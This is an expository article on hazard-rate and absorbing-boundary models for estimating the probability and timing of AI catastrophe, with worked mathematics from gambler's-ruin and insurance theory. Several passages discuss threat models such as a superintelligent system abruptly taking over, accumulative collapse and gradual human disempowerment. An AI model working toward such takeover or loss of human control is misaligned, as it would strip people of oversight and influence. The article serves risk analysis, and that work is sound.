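# Hitting probabilities and first-passage times in stochastic models of AI catastrophe

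## Constant hazard and absorbing boundaries: two ways to model catastrophe

Stochastic models of AI catastrophe treat humanity's survival alongside advanced artificial intelligence as a random process over time. People use them to estimate how likely an irreversible disaster is, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI, and when it might happen. The mathematics is older than this application. Actuaries use it to model insolvency, engineers to model machines wearing out, and ecologists to model species extinction.

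The two most important designs are the *constant-hazard model* and the *absorbing-boundary model*. The first assigns catastrophe the same probability in every period. The second tracks a *safety margin*, the distance between the present state of the world and irreversible catastrophe. The margin rises and falls over time, and catastrophe occurs when it first reaches zero.

The two models differ on whether surviving this century makes the next one safer. Under a constant hazard it does not, by construction. With an absorbing boundary, it depends on how much margin is left before the boundary when this century ends.

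### Hazard and survival

Let $T$ be the date of the catastrophe, counted from today. The *survival function* $S(t) = P(T > t)$ is the probability that catastrophe has not happened by time $t$. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Tjelmeland, in *TMA4275 Lifetime analysis*, writes it as a limit over ever shorter intervals, where the vertical bar means "given that":

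$$h(t) = \lim_{\Delta t \to 0} \frac{P(t \le T < t + \Delta t \mid T \ge t)}{\Delta t}$$

The *cumulative hazard* $H$ adds up the hazard rate over a period. If the rate is constant, $H$ is simply the rate times the length of the period. The probabilities of survival and of catastrophe over that period are then

$$S = e^{-H}, \qquad P = 1 - e^{-H},$$

with $e \approx 2.718$. The exponential comes from multiplication. Surviving a year means surviving January, then February, and so on, so the monthly survival chances multiply. Slicing the year ever more finely turns that product into $e^{-H}$.

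*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a constant hazard of 0.01 a month for a year produces a cumulative hazard $H$ of 0.12 and a probability of losing control of AI of $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the model counts only the first loss of control. This correction hardly matters over one year, but over a century at the same rate, $H$ is 12 and the chance of survival is about six in a million.

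The figure of 1 percent a month comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that regulators might hold each AI company's existential risk below that level. Hazards from separate sources add, so three companies at the cap would together produce a cumulative hazard of 0.36 in a year, or a 30 percent chance of catastrophe.

The formula also gives the cumulative hazard for a given probability of catastrophe. Gan starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the proposed cap. In it, the group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent over an 18-month period in which AI development runs at full speed. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of $\ln 4$, about 1.39, or an average of nearly 8 percent a month.

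### What a constant hazard leaves out

If the hazard never changes, survival declines exponentially: $S(t) = e^{-ht}$. Take a world that has already lasted $s$ years. Its chance of lasting another $t$ is

$$\frac{e^{-h(s+t)}}{e^{-hs}} = e^{-ht},$$

and $s$ has dropped out. Statisticians call this property *memorylessness*. A civilisation with a constant hazard of 1 percent a year can expect another hundred years, and after surviving a thousand it can still expect another hundred.

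Some dangers, such as asteroids and supernovas, pose a roughly constant hazard. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* derives the exponential curve from disasters that strike at random at a rate $\lambda$, each with a probability $p$ of killing everyone. The hazard is $p\lambda$, whatever the distribution of smaller disasters. The fossil record partly supports a constant hazard. Extinction rates within families of organisms seem to stay about level, although in one group of marine microfossils the rate roughly doubled, from 0.08 to 0.17 per million years, as a species aged from 1 to 40 million years.

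A fixed rate is harder to defend for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the view of AI development as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good objection to a constant hazard but not to hazard models in general, since a modeller can let the hazard depend on those choices.

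Gan's model divides the hazard into two parts. *State hazard* accrues per month spent at a capability level, because a deployed system has more chances to do harm the longer it runs. *Step hazard* accrues per unit of capability gained, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger system. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that scales both down, and adding $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) to the stock halves the hazard. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same ingredients and treats catastrophe as an absorbing state, a permanent loss of human control.

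So a hazard model can account for past effort, but these two leave out past luck. Capability and knowledge follow a fixed course once a laboratory has settled how to divide its computing power, given how productive its safety research is. Two worlds on the same plan then face the same hazard on the same date, even if one has had a quiet decade and the other has had several near misses.

Aalen and Gjessing (2001) make a related criticism of medical statistics in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*. They argue that events such as death from a disease, unlike pure accidents, are the end points of some development, which standard methods ignore because it is mostly unknown. They prefer to model this development, even speculatively, and derive the hazard rate from it.

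### From coin tosses to a moving margin

The simplest process of this kind is a *random walk*, a position that changes by a random amount at each time step. Redner (2022), in *A First Look at First-Passage Processes*, introduces the subject with an investor who buys a share at 100 dollars. The price moves up or down by one dollar a day. The investor will sell if the price reaches 200 dollars, and the company is bankrupt if it reaches zero.

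If the price is equally likely to rise or fall by a dollar each day, the average price stays at 100 dollars while the range of likely prices widens. It widens slowly because the rises and falls mostly cancel. The typical distance from the starting price grows with the square root of the number of days, to about 10 dollars after 100 days and 100 dollars after 10,000, if nothing stops the walk first.

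Bankruptcy stops the walk, so zero is an *absorbing boundary*, a value the walk never leaves once it gets there. Without that rule, the price could fall below zero and then recover, and the calculation would count a company that had already failed as healthy.

Suppose catastrophe occurs when a safety margin falls to zero or below. The margin starts at 1 and changes once a year with the toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 0.22 and tails subtracts 0.18. The margin gains 0.02 a year on average, so the world is slowly getting safer, but each toss moves it by about ten times that amount. The quickest route to catastrophe is six tails in a row from the start, which has a probability of 1 in 64.

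Yearly tosses are an arbitrary choice. With monthly tosses the steps would have to shrink to about +0.059 and −0.056 to keep the same average gain and the same spread over a year. As the tosses become more frequent and the steps smaller, the jagged walk approaches a continuous path called *Brownian motion* with drift. Mathematicians write it as

$$dX = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

Here $X$ is the margin, and $dX$ is its change over a very short time $dt$. This change is the sum of a steady part, $\mu\,dt$, and a random part, $\sigma\,dW$, where $W$ is standard Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of fair coin tossing. Over $t$ years, $W$ changes by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with average zero and variance $t$ (variance is the square of the typical spread), independent of everything earlier.

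The *drift* $\mu$ is the average change in the margin per year, and positive drift leads away from catastrophe. The *volatility* $\sigma$ is the size of the random movement, which has variance $\sigma^2$ per year.

The coin above corresponds to this running example:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting margin | $x$ | 1 |
| Drift | $\mu$ | 0.02 a year |
| Volatility | $\sigma$ | 0.2 per square-root year |

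These numbers are illustrative and chosen only for convenience, since nobody has measured a safety margin for AI. Setting the starting margin to 1 fixes the unit, so a drift of 0.02 means the margin gains 2 percent of today's value each year.

Volatility has an odd unit because the variances of independent shocks add, so their typical combined size grows with the square root of time. In the running example, the random part is typically 0.2 over one year, 0.4 over four years and 2 over a hundred. The steady part grows in proportion to time, so it is 0.02, 0.08 and 2 over the same periods. The random part is therefore much larger in the first few years, and the steady part matches it only after a century. This is why a margin with favourable drift can still hit zero, and why most of the danger comes early.

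The *first-passage time* is the date on which the margin first reaches zero. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review models of this form under the name "first hitting time" and describe each by its process, starting value and boundary. In one of their examples, a labour strike, the process is the distance between the positions of management and workers, and the strike ends when that distance first reaches zero.

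They note that in most applications nobody can observe the process directly. An unobservable safety margin is therefore not unusual, though it makes the parameters hard to estimate. They also point out that a process drifting away from its boundary may never reach it. In the running example, the probability that it ever does is $e^{-2\mu x/\sigma^2}$, or about 37 percent.

### Memory

In the running example, the standard formula for first-passage times gives a 32 percent chance of catastrophe in the first century. If the world survives that century, the chance in the second is about 5 percent. With a constant hazard set to give 32 percent in the first century, the chance is also 32 percent in each later century, if the world survives that long.

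The 5 percent is an average over all the surviving worlds, whose risks vary widely. A world that ends the century with a margin of 3 has a 5 percent chance of ever reaching zero, while one whose margin has fallen to 0.3 has a 74 percent chance, double the chance at the start. A world's future risk depends on its remaining margin, which is the net result of every earlier gain and setback. Surviving the century therefore does not guarantee that a world is safer than when it began.

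The two models also differ in how past safety effort affects later risk. If a safety programme halves a constant hazard of 1 percent a year for ten years and then lapses, it raises the chance of surviving to any later date by about 5 percent of its former value, but the eleventh year is as dangerous as it would have been without the programme. In an absorbing-boundary model, a programme that adds 0.1 to the margin leaves it 0.1 higher on every later date, so the later years are less dangerous too.

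The two models also differ in the far future, because any constant hazard above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. A constant hazard therefore rules out by assumption the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now and will be very low later if humanity survives. Thorstad (2022) examines this hypothesis in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. But permanent survival doesn't strictly require a margin. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* observes that it is also possible if the hazard falls fast enough. For example, if a hazard of 1 percent a year shrinks continuously at 2 percent a year, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.5, and the chance of surviving forever is about 61 percent.

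Two complications, both from Aalen and Gjessing, blur the contrast. One is selection. In a mixed population the frailest members tend to fail first, so the group's hazard can fall even if no individual's does. Uncertainty about a single world has the same effect. Suppose an analyst gives even odds to a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a constant hazard of 2 percent. After a century of survival, the analyst should put 87 percent on the lower figure, and the average hazard drops from 1.05 percent to about 0.35. The average drops because survival is evidence that the world was probably fairly safe all along, although its actual hazard has not changed. Selection also explains some of the improvement in the running example, since the unluckiest worlds have already dropped out.

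A moving process can also produce a constant hazard, so a constant hazard does not prove that the underlying state is fixed. Aalen and Gjessing describe a walk on five steps above an absorbing floor. It climbs at a rate of 1.5 and descends at a rate of 1, but cannot go above the fifth step. Wherever the walk starts, the distribution of survivors across the steps stabilizes with 3.7 percent on the lowest step, so the hazard levels off at 0.037. In the running example, the hazard never levels off above zero, because the margin has no ceiling and the survivors keep drifting away from the boundary.

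Which model suits AI better depends largely on how the catastrophe would happen. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions wear down institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative case closely resembles an absorbing-boundary model, in which a shock that would be harmless at a margin of 2 is fatal at 0.1. Kasirzadeh's argument is qualitative and does not give a value for the critical threshold.

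A decisive catastrophe looks more like a hazard, at least from outside, but it may still happen when a safety margin runs out. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff with brakes that may work less well than expected. The fall would be sudden, but the distance to the edge would have been shrinking for some time.

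A model can also contain both. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe an AI agent's risk profile as a hidden state that fluctuates continuously and tends to return to its usual level, and they add an irreversible event with its own hazard rate. In their model, monitoring can help with the gradual movements but not with the irreversible event, because they assume that the event's timing does not depend on anything the monitors do. Only measures taken beforehand can lower that hazard in the model.

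## Choosing what moves and what counts as catastrophe

The running example starts with a safety margin of 1, but we have not yet defined what the margin measures. Applying the example to AI requires choosing a quantity that moves, a value at which catastrophe occurs and, optionally, a second value at which the danger ends for good.

The choice of unit matters little. Because a hidden process can't be observed, Lee and Whitmore treat its unit as arbitrary and set its variance to 1. To do the same in the running example, we divide everything by 0.2, giving a starting margin of 5, a drift of 0.1 and a volatility of 1. The chance of ever reaching zero is still 37 percent, but it would change a lot if zero were placed elsewhere.

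### Candidates for the margin

The candidate variable closest to existing AI models is the lead of safety knowledge over capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) measures safety knowledge by its effect on the hazard. In its illustrative calibration, a year of safety research at the normal pace adds 1.03 units of knowledge, which multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by 0.36.

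Gan shows that to keep the hazard from deployed systems under a ceiling $c$, a laboratory needs a stock of safety knowledge equal to $\ln(h/c)$, where $h$ is the hazard without any safety research. If $h$ is 8 percent a month and $c$ is 1 percent, the laboratory needs $\ln 8$, or 2.08 units, which is about two years of work. A modeller can define the laboratory's lead as the stock it has minus the stock it needs. A new system that doubles $h$ reduces the lead by 0.69 units, or eight months of research. In Gan's model, capability and knowledge follow a fixed course, so a modeller who wants the lead to fluctuate has to add surprises, such as a safety technique that fails on a new system.

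When the lead is zero, the hazard equals the ceiling, but no catastrophe has occurred, and a pause would let research rebuild the lead. Even at a lead of −4.6, where the hazard is 1 per month, the world has a 37 percent chance of getting through the month without one. No value of the lead is irreversible in itself, so the lead is better modeled as setting a hazard rate than as a margin with an absorbing boundary.

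Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar quantity, the gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to monitor and interrupt them. They concede that neither has an agreed measure. They also note that a widening gap doesn't show that control is inadequate, since the existing safeguards may be stronger than needed.

Institutional resilience is a more natural absorbing margin. One unit could be a shock the size of the COVID-19 pandemic, so a margin of 2 would mean society could withstand two at once. Disruptions lower the margin, and repairs and reforms raise it. It is harder to say whether reaching zero is irreversible. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global, but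 a weaker one to expect it to be permanent.

It is also unclear how resilience would change as it runs low. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios such as Kasirzadeh's contain only feedback that makes things worse, whereas real societies notice trouble and respond to it. This is somewhat unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose sketch of the path includes local recoveries, but the scenario itself does move in only one direction. In a diffusion model, the disagreement is about how drift depends on the margin. If failures cause more failures, drift falls as the margin shrinks, and if alarm leads to repair, it rises. The constant drift of the running example leaves out both effects. Jedlička's argument is qualitative, so it does not indicate which is larger.

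The balance of power between humans and AI can shift through open conflict, as in Park and Tegmark's conflict model, or without it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that competition will push companies and states to replace people with AI even if no AI system seeks power. They suggest several measures of human influence, including labour's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Labour's share has stayed near 60 percent in the United States for over a century. A model could track either measure in percentage points.

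Zero on such a scale is easy to define but may be the wrong place for the boundary. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which labour's share falls towards zero while people live well on investments or public payments. They would still count this as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct the economy. Governments have so far depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and police. A state that gets its revenue and security from AI would have less reason to return power to its citizens and could suppress a revolt before it started, so the loss could become irreversible. On this argument, the important quantity is people's ability to take power back, which could disappear well before their share of income does.

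### Where to put the boundaries

An absorbing boundary has to mark an irreversible outcome, because the calculation stops there. If the modeller puts catastrophe at a margin of 0.25 when the true point of no return is zero, the running example's chance of catastrophe rises from 37 to 47 percent. Of the worlds that hit this boundary, 22 percent would never have reached zero.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate three endpoints: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. These can happen on very different dates. For example, a population that can no longer reproduce has not yet gone extinct. The first-passage time should usually be the date when recovery becomes impossible, because nothing people do afterwards can change the outcome.

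That date may pass without anyone noticing. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes an AI system by a single coordinate, such as its degree of misalignment, and a separate random parameter. While the parameter is below a critical value, misalignment stays close to zero. Above that value, the safe equilibrium disappears and misalignment jumps. Someone who tracked only misalignment would see a system that looked safe until the parameter crossed the critical value, so the margin in this model should be measured as the parameter's distance from that value.

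The modeller can also add an upper boundary for lasting safety, like the 200 dollars at which Redner's investor sells. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) effectively has one, because in its model the danger ends once AI surpasses top human experts in every field. One possible reason is that such a system, if still under control, could help align its successors.

In the running example, adding an upper boundary at 3 lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 37 to 33 percent, since most worlds that reach 3 would have survived anyway. If the drift is zero, the same boundary lowers the chance from certainty to two in three. A modeller who is pessimistic about drift should therefore check carefully whether worlds that reach the boundary would stay safe. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason for doubt, because in their scenario people lose influence even though each AI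 system does what its operators ask. Solving the technical problem of alignment would end the danger from misaligned successors but would not prevent this loss of influence.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh distinguishes abrupt, decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. This distinction helps decide when a diffusing margin is appropriate, because the two kinds start and spread differently. Kasirzadeh traces the decisive kind to a single superintelligent system that can reach almost every part of society at once, and the accumulative kind to many AI systems that each do limited damage in their own area, which then compounds. In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses have weakened trust and markets. AI-driven cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents, and the crisis spreads to finance, public order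 and eventually war.

A diffusing margin suits accumulative catastrophes because if many small shocks are roughly independent, their sum roughly follows a bell curve, whatever the individual shocks look like. The coin tosses in the running example turn into Brownian motion for the same reason. The independence assumption is weak here, since Kasirzadeh's disruptions amplify one another and their combined swings would be larger than those of independent shocks.

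A model with continuous paths represents a sudden takeover badly, because the margin has to pass through every value on its way down. In the running example, the chance of reaching zero within the first year is about 1 in 3 million. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover next year at 1 percent could match that figure by doubling the volatility to 0.4. But the chance of catastrophe at some point would then rise to 78 percent, while the chance in the first month would still be practically zero. A hazard rate of 1 percent a year spreads the danger evenly over the first year. A constant rate would make catastrophe certain eventually, but the modeller can let it fall in later years without changing next year's figure. A margin that can jump also allows for a takeover in the first month.

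Kasirzadeh's accumulative path still needs a trigger, so it is not a pure diffusion either. Reliability engineers have models that combine gradual wear with sudden shocks. In *A random shock model with mixed effect* (2014), a machine can fail because its wear reaches a threshold, because it breaks down at random at some failure rate, or because a shock destroys it. Shocks that don't destroy the machine can add to its wear. The blackouts in Kasirzadeh's scenario resemble a shock that destroys a machine only because it is already worn.

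### The case against a single number

Using a single margin discards information that can matter a lot. Suppose a society has an economic margin and a political margin, and catastrophe occurs if either reaches zero. The two move independently, each with the drift and volatility of the running example. If both start at 1, the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. If one starts at 1.9 and the other at 0.1, their average is still 1, but the chance is 92 percent.

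Tracking the weaker margin instead of the average doesn't solve the problem. With margins of 1 and 5, the weaker one is again 1, but the chance of catastrophe is 37 percent instead of 60 percent.

A policy can also move the margins in opposite directions. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a government that taxes AI companies and supports citizens who have lost their jobs. People keep their incomes, but the government no longer depends on their taxes, and they now depend on its payments. An index that averaged the two margins might show no change, or even an improvement.

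Chemists meet the same difficulty when they use one number, a *reaction coordinate*, to follow a molecule with thousands of moving parts as it changes from one stable shape to another. *Data-driven Computation of Molecular Reaction Coordinates* (2017) shows that when the coordinate is bad, molecules that start at the same value have substantially different futures. *Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary Conditions* (2026) reports that the two stable shapes share some values of almost any single coordinate. If the same is true of AI risk, some ruined worlds would have the same score as some safe ones, and no value of the score could separate the two.

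The ideal coordinate is what chemists call the *committor*, which *Nonequilibrium Optimal Reaction Coordinates for Diffusion* (2023) defines as the probability of reaching one end state before the other from a given starting point. For AI, that would be the probability of catastrophe before lasting safety. But this is the probability the modeller wanted to compute in the first place, and computing it requires a model with all the dimensions. The committor also leaves out timing, since two worlds with the same chance of catastrophe may face it in different centuries.

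One alternative is to track several margins. Lee and Whitmore describe medical models with a separate process and boundary for each cause of death. A worker exposed to diesel exhaust may die of lung cancer while also having advanced heart disease, and a model with several dimensions can estimate how close the heart was to failing. Such a model needs a drift and a volatility for every margin, plus the correlations between margins, and nobody has measured even one set of these parameters for AI.

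The objection is therefore strongest against a single margin meant to describe the safety of the whole world, and a margin for one pathway is easier to defend. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly reject a universal risk equation, arguing that accidents, misuse and competition have different causes and call for different safeguards.

### Additive and proportional margins

The running example is *additive*: a typical shock has the same size whether the margin is 3 or 0.3. Money, computing power and populations behave differently, because their gains and losses tend to scale with the amount already there. For such a *proportional* margin, write the resource as $M$, its average growth rate as $m$ and its volatility as $s$:

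$$dM = mM\,dt + sM\,dW.$$

Volatility hurts a proportional resource even if gains and losses are equally likely. A fund that gains 20 percent one year and loses 20 percent the next turns 100 into 96. Logarithms show how large the effect is. For a small proportional change $r$, $\ln(1+r)$ is approximately $r - r^2/2$. Over a short time $dt$, the average of $r$ is $m\,dt$ and the average of $r^2$ is $s^2\,dt$, so

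$$d\ln M = \left(m - \frac{s^2}{2}\right)dt + s\,dW.$$

The logarithm is an additive margin with volatility $s$ and drift $m - s^2/2$. *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion* (Peters and Klein, 2012) illustrates the $-s^2/2$ correction with $m = 0.05$ and $s^2 = 0.2$. If time is in years, the average over all possible paths grows at 5 percent a year, while a typical path shrinks at 5 percent. After 50 years, the average is about 12 times the starting value and the median is 8 percent of it, because a few extremely lucky paths pull up the average.

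A resource that changes in proportion to its size never reaches zero, so the modeller has to choose a floor above zero at which the resource is too small to recover. The margin is $X = \ln(M/\text{floor})$. If $m$ is at most $s^2/2$, this margin has no upward drift, and ruin is certain however large the resource is at the start.

A resource that grows at 4 percent a year with a volatility of 0.2, and starts at 2.72 times its floor, has the same chance of ruin as the running example. Doubling the volatility separates them:

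| Margin | Chance of ruin, volatility 0.2 | Chance of ruin, volatility 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, drift fixed at 0.02 | 37% | 78% |
| Proportional, growth fixed at 0.04 | 37% | 100% |

Ecologists routinely use such floors. *Life‐history strategy and extinction risk in the warm desert perennial spring ephemeral* models a rare desert plant and counts the population as lost when it falls below 200 individuals. The population grows by about 9 percent a year on average, but good and bad years differ so much that it has a 47 percent chance of falling below the floor within 50 years.

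Positive drift in a resource's logarithm is not enough to make the resource safe. Suppose the logarithms of two resources both drift up by 0.02 a year from a margin of 1. If one has a volatility of 0.1 and the other 0.2, their chances of ruin are 2 percent and 37 percent. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* makes the corresponding point for biology in its title, since the geometric mean measures typical growth.

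The right form depends on the quantity being modelled. The lead of safety knowledge is already a logarithm, because each unit multiplies the hazard by the same factor, so an additive margin fits and subtracting $s^2/2$ again would be a mistake. A reserve of money or computing power needs the proportional form. Resilience is proportional if a weakened society suffers smaller shocks, and additive if the shocks stay the same size. The additive form seems more plausible, since a cyberattack is no smaller when its target is fragile.

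The correction also explains an early stochastic model of AI progress. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) assumed that once AI does its own engineering, its level $A$ grows at a rate of $kA^2$, which would take it to infinity in finite time. He then added noise of size $\sigma A^2$. With $k = 0.01$, the explosion comes after 100 periods if there is no noise, but simulations with $\sigma = 0.1$ showed no explosion within 200 periods.

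In this model the logarithm of $A$ drifts at $kA - \sigma^2A^2/2$, which turns negative once $A$ exceeds $2k/\sigma^2$. For these values the threshold is 2, only twice the starting level. When Kendiukhov set both parameters to 0.05, the threshold was 40, and some runs exploded after about 26, 85 or 180 periods while others never did. *Population explosion suppressed by noise* studies the same effect in models of populations. The effect depends on the noise growing as fast as $A^2$, which Kendiukhov assumed rather than estimated from data. The model describes the growth of capability and contains no catastrophe, so the result is not evidence that volatility makes AI safer.

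## Computing whether catastrophe ever happens

Once a model has a margin, a boundary and a rule for how the margin moves, we can calculate the hitting probability. The oldest version of the problem is the *gambler's ruin*, in which a player with limited money bets one unit at a time and may eventually run out.

### The gambler's ruin

Suppose the margin rises by one unit with probability $p$ and falls by one unit with probability $q = 1 - p$, independently at each step. Let $r_i$ be the probability of ruin from a margin of $i$. The lecture notes *Gambler's ruin* find it by looking one step ahead. After that step the margin is either $i+1$ or $i-1$, and how it got there no longer matters, so

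$$r_i = p\,r_{i+1} + q\,r_{i-1}.$$

A player at zero is already ruined, so $r_0 = 1$. To keep the problem finite, we assume the player also stops on reaching some large margin $N$, so $r_N = 0$.

Because $p + q = 1$, the left side equals $p\,r_i + q\,r_i$. Collecting terms, as Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, does for the chance of winning, gives

$$r_i - r_{i+1} = \frac{q}{p}\,(r_{i-1} - r_i).$$

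Each extra unit of margin therefore reduces the chance of ruin by $q/p$ times as much as the unit before it. Write $\rho$ for this ratio. If the first unit reduces the chance by $d$, the second reduces it by $\rho d$, the third by $\rho^2 d$, and so on. All $N$ reductions must add up to 1, since the chance falls from 1 at zero to 0 at $N$. That fixes $d$, and adding up the reductions that still lie above $i$ gives

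$$r_i = \frac{\rho^i - \rho^N}{1 - \rho^N}.$$

If $p$ is exactly one half, all the reductions are equal and $r_i = 1 - i/N$.

Now let $N$ grow, so that the player never stops voluntarily. If $p$ is above one half, $\rho$ is below 1, the terms in $\rho^N$ vanish, and the chance of ruin is

$$r_i = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^i.$$

If $p$ is one half or less, the chance of ruin tends to 1 for every starting margin. With a margin of 10, small changes in the odds matter a great deal:

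| Chance of a rise, $p$ | Chance of ruin from a margin of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.51 | 67% |
| 0.52 | 45% |
| 0.55 | 13% |
| 0.60 | 2% |

Sigman applies the result to an insurer that earns a dollar a day and on some days pays a claim of two dollars. If claims come on half of all days or more, no reserve is large enough to save the company. In palaeobiology, *Extinction is Forever* (Christie, 2023) uses the same game to teach students why extinction is inevitable. That is true of a population whose size is equally likely to go up or down, but one with even a slight upward tendency may never die out. Even when extinction is certain given unlimited time, it may take far longer than anyone cares about.

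### From single steps to a diffusion

A rise in the current margin $X$ multiplies $\rho^X$ by $\rho$, and a fall divides it by $\rho$. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is the present value of $\rho^X$, because $p\rho = q$ and $q/\rho = p$. A quantity with this property is called a *martingale*. A player's wealth in a fair game is another example.

MIT's *Martingales and stopping times II* (2013) uses the continuous version of this idea for Brownian motion. The task is to find a number $\gamma$ for which $e^{-\gamma X}$ is a fair game. Over a short time $dt$ the margin changes by a bell-curve amount with mean $\mu\,dt$ and variance $\sigma^2 dt$, and this multiplies $e^{-\gamma X}$ by

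$$\exp\left(-\gamma\mu\,dt + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2\,dt\right)$$

on average. The multiplier is 1 if $\gamma = 2\mu/\sigma^2$. In the running example $\gamma$ is 1, and the yearly coin toss shows that the game is very nearly fair. The margin starts at 1 and moves to 1.22 or 0.82, so $e^{-X}$ starts at 0.3679 and averages 0.3678 a year later.

With positive drift the margin has only two possible fates. Either it hits zero, where $e^{-\gamma X}$ equals 1, or it escapes upwards for good and $e^{-\gamma X}$ shrinks to 0. The average over these two fates is just the probability of the first. Since the game is fair, that average must equal the starting value, and so

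$$P(\text{ever}) = \begin{cases} e^{-2\mu x/\sigma^2} & \text{if } \mu > 0, \\ 1 & \text{if } \mu \le 0. \end{cases}$$

For the running example this is $e^{-1}$, or 36.8 percent.

A game that is fair at every moment is not always fair at the end. MIT gives the example of a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss and so is sure to finish a dollar ahead in a fair game, provided that nobody limits the debt. Fairness at the end does follow here because $e^{-\gamma X}$ stays between 0 and 1. It would not follow for the margin itself when the drift is zero. The margin is then a fair game, and its average stays at 1 on every date because a shrinking number of surviving worlds have huge margins, yet the margin eventually hits zero in every world.

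The discrete and continuous models give nearly the same probability of catastrophe. In the walk with $p = 0.52$, the margin grows by an average of 0.04 per step, with a variance of 0.9984. For a starting margin of 10, the diffusion formula with these values gives 44.88 percent, and the exact answer for the walk is 44.91 percent.

A walk in steps of one unit always lands on zero exactly, but the yearly coin toss in the running example can take the margin past zero, to as low as −0.16. The fair-game argument still applies if $\gamma$ is adjusted to 1.007, but the quantity at ruin is now between 1 and 1.17 instead of exactly 1, so the chance of ruin is between 31 and 37 percent. The diffusion's figure is at the top of that range, mainly because it also counts worlds whose margin would touch zero between tosses.

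### The adjustment coefficient

Insurers call $\gamma$ the *adjustment coefficient*, the rate at which the hitting probability falls per unit of margin. In the running example each additional unit of margin divides the chance of catastrophe by 2.72:

| Starting margin | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

Adding 0.69 units of margin halves the chance of catastrophe from any starting point. Doubling the drift has the same effect as doubling the margin, because the formula depends on them only through their product. The chance rises smoothly as the drift approaches zero, and is 95 percent at a drift of 0.001.

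The probability that catastrophe ever happens depends on drift and variance only through their ratio. A policy that halves both tends to delay catastrophe but leaves this probability unchanged.

In *Logarithmic asymptotics for probability of component-wise ruin in a two-dimensional Brownian model*, Dębicki, Ji and Rolski (2019) study the probability $P(u)$ that an insurer's two lines of business are both ruined when each has its own starting capital $u$. They define the adjustment coefficient as the limit of $-\ln P(u)/u$ as $u$ grows. It depends essentially on the correlation between the two lines.

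For AI, this corresponds to a catastrophe that requires two safeguards to fail. If each behaves like the running example and they are independent, the chance that both fail is 14 percent and the coefficient is 2. If they are perfectly correlated, the second safeguard adds nothing, so the figures are again 37 percent and 1. Counting safeguards without checking whether the same events weaken all of them could therefore be badly misleading.

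The diffusion is an approximation when real setbacks are sudden jumps. Cohen and Young (2019), in *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model*, compare the diffusion with the standard insurance model, where income is steady and claims arrive at random. They give the exact ruin probability for exponentially distributed claims. An average of one claim a year, with an average size of 0.14, reproduces the drift and volatility of the running example. From a margin of 1, the exact chance of ruin is 36.5 percent, almost the same as the diffusion's figure. From a margin of 5, it is 1.1 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for the diffusion.

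The good agreement at a margin of 1 is partly luck, since the main error term happens to be zero there. At larger margins, the lumpy model's adjustment coefficient of 0.88 determines how fast the chance of catastrophe falls, and the diffusion understates the risk to a well-protected world. Cohen and Young prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of claims. If claims were 100 times as frequent and a tenth as large, the chance of catastrophe from a margin of 5 would be 0.71 percent, and the error would fall by about nine tenths.

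### Adding a boundary for lasting safety

Suppose the danger ends for good if the margin reaches an upper boundary $L$. The fair game now stops at one of two values, 1 at catastrophe or $e^{-\gamma L}$ at safety. Setting the average of the two equal to the starting value gives

$$P(\text{catastrophe first}) = \frac{e^{-2\mu x/\sigma^2} - e^{-2\mu L/\sigma^2}}{1 - e^{-2\mu L/\sigma^2}}.$$

This has the same form as the gambler's formula with a stopping point at $N$. If the drift is zero, the margin itself is the fair game, and the chance is $1 - x/L$. The formula also works for negative drift, where an upper boundary is the only way to survive. With a starting margin of 1 and a volatility of 0.2, it gives:

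| Upper boundary | Drift −0.02 | Drift 0 | Drift 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51% | 33% | 19% |
| 2 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
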